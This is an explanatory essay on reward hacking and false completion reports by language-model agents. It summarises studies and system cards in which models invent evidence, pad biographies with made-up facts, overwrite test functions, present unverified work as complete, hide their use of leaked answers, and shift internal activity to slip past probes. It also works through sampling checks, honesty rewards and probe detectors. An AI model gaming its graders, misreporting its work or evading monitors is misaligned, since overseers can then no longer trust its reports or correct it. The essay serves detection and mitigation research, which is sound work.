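*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human feedback makes wrong answers harder for people to catch. In one task, a model with 7 billion parameters read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of the same size wrote a program. Two of the three training rewards were reward models fitted to human judgements. The third gave full marks to any program that passed its two simplest tests, because people checking programs in a pilot study mostly wrote a few simple tests.

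People then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each question and ten for each program. The false-positive rates cover only items that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | False positives before | False positives after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
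| Questions, votes from a public chatbot comparison site | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and could pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, whereas faulty programs from before training typically failed the first. In one example, the program from before training passed 58.3 percent of the full set of tests and the one from after training passed only 26.8 percent, but the evaluator accepted only the second. Carelessness doesn't explain the result, since evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs from after training.

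Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true reward. These models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the flaws in the reward caused the problem, though the models were small and the evaluators had little time.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) give a simpler example in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to write one-paragraph biographies of famous people. A language model extracted the factual claims from each biography, and a second checked them against the start of the person's Wikipedia article. The detail score was the number of claims divided by 15, capped at 1. The correctness score was the share of claims that the article supported. A third score covered general quality, and a small penalty discouraged very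 simple prose.

In the control runs, the three scores had equal weight. In the other runs, detail counted double. These are the averages on test biographies, with ten training runs for each reward:

| | Before training | Equal weights | Detail counted double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.96 |
| Correctness | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.11 |
| Quality | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.39 |

When detail counted double, the model padded its biographies with invented dates, places and awards. On average, a biography went from about 4 or 5 claims, with one supported, to at least 14, with one or two supported. Some unsupported claims may have been true but missing from the excerpt, but the control runs used the same check and their correctness score more than doubled.

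The reward being trained on rose from 1.26 to 2.42, so a developer who watched only that number would have seen steady success. Returning to equal weights would not have exposed the fault either, because the three scores add up to 1.46 in the last column and 1.40 in the control column before the penalty. A developer needs to plot the correctness score separately, because the total can rise while correctness, its most important part, falls.

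### False completion claims in system cards

AI laboratories publish a system card with each major model, and recent cards report how often agents claim work they have not done. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) describes a test that uses records of coding work with clear signs of failure, such as failing tests. The model receives each record as if the work were its own, and a user asks for a summary. A summary that doesn't mention the failures counts as dishonest.

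Earlier Claude models gave dishonest summaries more than half the time on records in which the original model had misled the user. Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency's account of the card, gives rates of 65.2 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 4.6 percent for Fable 5. Because Anthropic chose the records this way, the rates don't estimate ordinary behaviour, and the difference between models is more meaningful than either rate.

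OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports rates of deception in conversations representative of real use. A monitor that read the models' private reasoning flagged about 4.8 percent of responses from o3, an earlier model, and 2.1 percent from the reasoning version of GPT-5. OpenAI estimated that 81 percent of its flags were correct and that it caught 84 percent of deceptive responses. The figures cover several kinds of deception, not only false claims of completion.

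To test GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had it respond to the openings of real ChatGPT conversations and had a judge classify the responses. The results predict that it will misrepresent its work about 30 percent less often than GPT-5.5. The evidence is only moderately strong because OpenAI tested many categories without correcting for the number of comparisons, and its simulated rates are typically off by a factor of 1.5. Comparing two simulations should cancel some of that error.

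The same card describes a case from OpenAI's internal use in which GPT-5.6 Sol edited a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation, although it knew it had not. When a user challenged the claim, the model found that the script assigned the expected answer instead of computing it. The card also reports a weakness in monitors that read only the reasoning. On tasks with broken tools, the model often planned in its reasoning to disclose the problem, then presented unverified work as complete in its final message. A monitor for false claims therefore has to read the final message too.

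#### Whether flawed graders cause the claims

These rates show that models overclaim, but not why. OpenAI's GPT-5 card mentions two possible sources: deceptive text in the original training data, and reinforcement learning that rewards tricking a fallible grader. An agent may also be wrong about what it did. Separating these causes requires training the same model with and without the flaw in the reward. Wen and colleagues, Wong and colleagues, and the *RLHS* study of shopping assistants all made this comparison, but none measured an agent's claims to have finished a task.

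In a second experiment by Wong and colleagues, a model wrote programs and could cheat by replacing the function that tested them. In some runs, a language-model judge penalised suspected cheating, and the programs that cheated then contained more reassuring material. Labelled test cases printed by the program rose from 5 to 21 percent of cheating programs, explanations after the code from 5 to 29 percent, and the printed line "All tests passed!" from 0 to 2 percent. Training against a fallible judge thus increased text that resembles a completion claim. However, each feature correlated only very weakly with the judge's errors, so it's unclear how much any of them helped the model escape detection.

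### Comparing the reward with real outcomes

The developer can check whether a reward still tracks success by regularly taking a random sample of high-reward attempts and finding out what actually happened. For refunds, this means checking the payment company's records. Rereading the transcript is a poor substitute, because a policy that has learned to fool the grader may also fool the reader, as happened in Wen and colleagues' experiments.

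Programmed checks also need auditing. In *TMAX*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) generated training tasks for agents that work in a computer terminal, each with its own checking program. They had GPT-5.6 Sol review the tasks, and it judged that 76.4 percent had checks too weak to enforce a correct solution and 10.9 percent revealed the answer at the start. The researchers repaired or dropped the faulty tasks before training. These percentages are estimates because a model made the judgements, but they are too high to justify treating an unaudited check as the true outcome.

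Suppose a refund agent makes several thousand attempts in each round of training. The reward model scores all of them, and software counts how many contain a claim that the refund was completed. The developer randomly picks 100 attempts that passed and looks up whether each refund was paid.

| Round | Claimed success | Passed by reward model | Real successes in 100 passed attempts | Verified success rate |
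|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% | 90 | 36% |
| 2 | 65% | 55% | 80 | 44% |
| 3 | 85% | 75% | 60 | 45% |
| 4 | 97% | 90% | 42 | 38% |

The last column is the pass rate multiplied by the share of checked attempts that succeeded. In round 3, for example, it is 60 percent of 75 percent, or 45 percent. This figure leaves out any successes that the reward model rejected, so the developer should also check some rejected attempts.

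If $p$ is the share of real successes in a sample of $n$ attempts, an approximate 95 percent confidence interval is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

This gives 80 percent plus or minus 8 points in round 2, and 60 percent plus or minus 10 points in round 3. The drop is 20 points, with an interval from about 8 to 32, so it is very unlikely to be chance. With only 25 checks per round, the interval for the same drop would run from about −5 to 45 points, and the developer couldn't be sure that anything had changed.

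Between those two rounds, the pass rate rose by 20 points, while the verified success rate rose by 1 point, with an interval from about −7 to 9. The gap between the two rates has clearly widened, so the developer should stop at round 3 instead of waiting for the verified rate to fall in round 4. It is best to set the stopping rule before training starts, because a rising reward makes it tempting to continue.

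The claim rate is useful because it takes very little compute to measure for every attempt. A rise is harmless if verified success rises with it. In round 3, the policy claims success in 85 percent of attempts and 45 percent are verified successes, so about 40 percent are false successes if nearly all the rejected attempts failed. A steady claim rate is less informative because the policy may be exploiting another indicator.

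Random samples usually catch common exploits but often miss rare ones. If 1 percent of the passed attempts use a particular trick, a sample of 100 misses it 37 percent of the time. The developer can also read the attempts with the highest rewards, where a new exploit is likely to appear first, but should leave them out of the estimated success rate because they are not a random selection.

### Relabelling attempts and retraining the reward model

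When the curves diverge, the developer already has some of the data needed to repair the reward model. In the example, the sample from round 3 contains 40 failures that the reward model passed and 60 successes. Adding all 100 to its training data, with correct labels, gives it examples of both the new behaviour and real success. Adding correctly labelled attempts that it rejected also gives it examples of any successes it missed. The developer can then retrain the reward model, repeat the crossed test with fresh attempts, and resume training from the policy saved after round 2, which had not yet learned much of the exploit.

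The Atari experiments of Ibarz and colleagues support this approach, since exploits persisted only when the researchers stopped updating the reward model. For language models, the nearest evidence comes from Wong and colleagues' study of cheating programs. They trained a probe, a small classifier that takes a network's internal activity as input, on programs from three runs in which the model had learned to cheat. When they repeated those runs with a penalty whenever the probe detected cheating, none ended in cheating.

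The probe also suppressed cheating in seven new runs. In those runs, however, the policy's internal activity shifted in ways that lowered the probe's score, which did not happen in the repeated runs. Examples from one run therefore gave only partial protection in another. The probe added a penalty to an existing reward, so the experiment doesn't test retraining the reward model itself.

Switching to another grader may not be enough. When Qwen3-4B trained against a judge based on the larger Qwen3 235B, that judge's accuracy dropped by 43 percent in the first three runs. The accuracy of three judges not used in training dropped by 30 to 34 percent on the same programs. All four had performed similarly on the test set before training. Stronger judges did generally hold up better when Wong and colleagues trained policies against them.

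They also simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. Those that were right 70 or 90 percent of the time prevented cheating at least as well as real monitors of similar or higher accuracy. A policy can learn which kinds of program a real monitor gets wrong, whereas random errors have no pattern to exploit. This is another reason to prefer fresh measurements to an accuracy figure from before training.

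### Rewarding honest reports

If the reward depends only on whether the grader judges that the agent succeeded, an agent that has failed can gain by claiming success but not by reporting failure. The developer can change this by scoring the report separately from the outcome. A real success might receive 1, an honestly reported failure 0.2, and a false claim that the grader detects a penalty $c$. A false claim that the grader misses still receives 1, because the grader classifies it as a real success.

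If the grader detects false claims with probability $q$, and an honest failure earns $h$, then a false claim pays whenever

$$(1-q) - qc > h, \quad \text{that is,} \quad q < \frac{1-h}{1+c}$$

With $h = 0.2$, the average reward for a false claim is:

| Penalty if detected | Grader detects 25% | Grader detects 50% | Grader detects 90% | Claiming pays if detection is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 80% |
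| 1 | 0.50 | 0.00 | −0.80 | 40% |
| 3 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −2.60 | 20% |

Without a penalty, lying still earns more than twice as much reward as honesty when the grader detects half of all false claims. With a penalty of 1, honesty earns more. But the grader has to detect half of the false claims the policy actually makes, and training favours the ones the grader misses. If detection falls to 25 percent, a penalty of 1 is no longer enough.

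A very large penalty for false claims can also lead an agent to understate its work. If the penalty is 3, the grader detects 90 percent of false claims, and reporting failure earns 0.2 whatever the outcome, an agent that is 70 percent sure a refund went through would average −0.08 by claiming success, so it does better to report failure. The developer can avoid this by rewarding accurate reports of uncertainty, such as "I submitted the refund but could not confirm the payment". The reward for honest failure also has to stay well below the reward for success, or the policy may learn to give up on difficult tasks.

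When training GPT-5, OpenAI gave the model tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. Some coding tasks needed network access that the agent didn't have. In other tasks, web tools returned errors or the user asked about a missing image. On a wholly impossible task, any claim of completion must be false, so the grader doesn't need to check the outcome.

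The card reports these rates of deceptive responses:

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 (reasoning version) |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |

The fall is large, but the two models differ in many other ways, so the reward may not account for all of it. The tests also closely resemble the training tasks. On AbstentionBench, a broader public set of questions that have no proper answer, the share that the model correctly declined rose only from 44 to 53 percent. Some of the improvement therefore seems specific to the kinds of task used in training, but the lower rate of flagged deception in realistic conversations suggests that some carried over.

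In one test in Anthropic's June 2026 card, Claude models could come across leaked answers while solving a problem. When the instructions described using leaked information as "cheating", all the models became less likely to mention that they had used it. The test changed the prompt, not the reward, but penalizing admitted misconduct might have a similar effect. An agent that breaks a rule and admits it should therefore score higher than one that hides the same violation.

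### Detecting false reports from internal activity

*MCAIR* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) looks for false completion reports in the agent's internal activity instead of its text. The researchers ran three open models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, on tasks such as reading a local file or downloading a document. Everything worked in some tasks, but in others they restricted the tools so that the agent could not do what the user had asked. People labelled the final reports of the failed attempts. Of 3,210 attempts, 940 ended in a false claim of success.

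The method records the model's internal activity at the start of every step. It combines the activity from the first step, a weighted average of the activity from the two or three steps before the last, and the activity from the last step, in which the agent writes its report. A probe uses this combination to estimate the probability that the report is false. The same calculation works on an unfinished attempt, using the steps so far.

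The probe's AUROC was 0.91 to 0.93 for the three models on tasks it had not trained on. The best language-model judge reached 0.83 to 0.84, although the judges were GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, which are well behind the best current models. The probe also worked on a style of prompt that Xu and colleagues had left out of its training.

The probe may be detecting something other than false reports. Xu and colleagues took the impossible tasks from an earlier study and had GPT-5.5 write the possible ones, so a task's wording could partly reveal whether it was possible. For one model, the estimated risk was already high in the early steps. Leaving out the first step lowered the AUROC to between 0.87 and 0.89, so recognising the task from its opening can't explain most of the result. But many of the accurate reports came from successful attempts, and a probe that detected only failure would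 also rank those correctly. A stricter test would compare false reports of success only with honest reports of failure.

When the estimated risk passes 50 percent, MCAIR prompts the agent to compare its progress with the evidence it has obtained. It does the same before the agent delivers its final report. Xu and colleagues tried this on two of the models with three kinds of instruction. These are the shares of attempts that ended in a false report:

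| Model | Instruction | Without MCAIR | With MCAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Don't give up easily | 57.9% | 18.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Neutral | 57.9% | 19.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Report any limitations | 37.7% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Don't give up easily | 80.9% | 19.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Neutral | 73.6% | 16.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Report any limitations | 33.1% | 9.8% |

The average fall is 40.6 percentage points. Asking for honesty removed a large part of the problem, and MCAIR removed much of what remained. The corrected agents still failed at the impossible tasks, but more of them reported the failure.

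These failures were staged, and nobody trained a policy against the probe. A similar detector was nearly perfect on a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but Wen and colleagues found that it did little better than chance on their own misleading model. So a developer would need to test a probe on false reports from the policy being trained.

Using the probe's output as a penalty is even riskier. In Wong and colleagues' programming runs, policies penalised by a probe first learned kinds of cheating that it missed, and later their internal activity shifted in ways that lowered the probe's score. When the researchers dropped flagged programs from training instead of penalising them, the internal shift did not occur, although some policies still learned to cheat in ways that the probe missed. It is safer to use the probe to select additional attempts for a person to check, and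 to keep estimating real success from the random sample.
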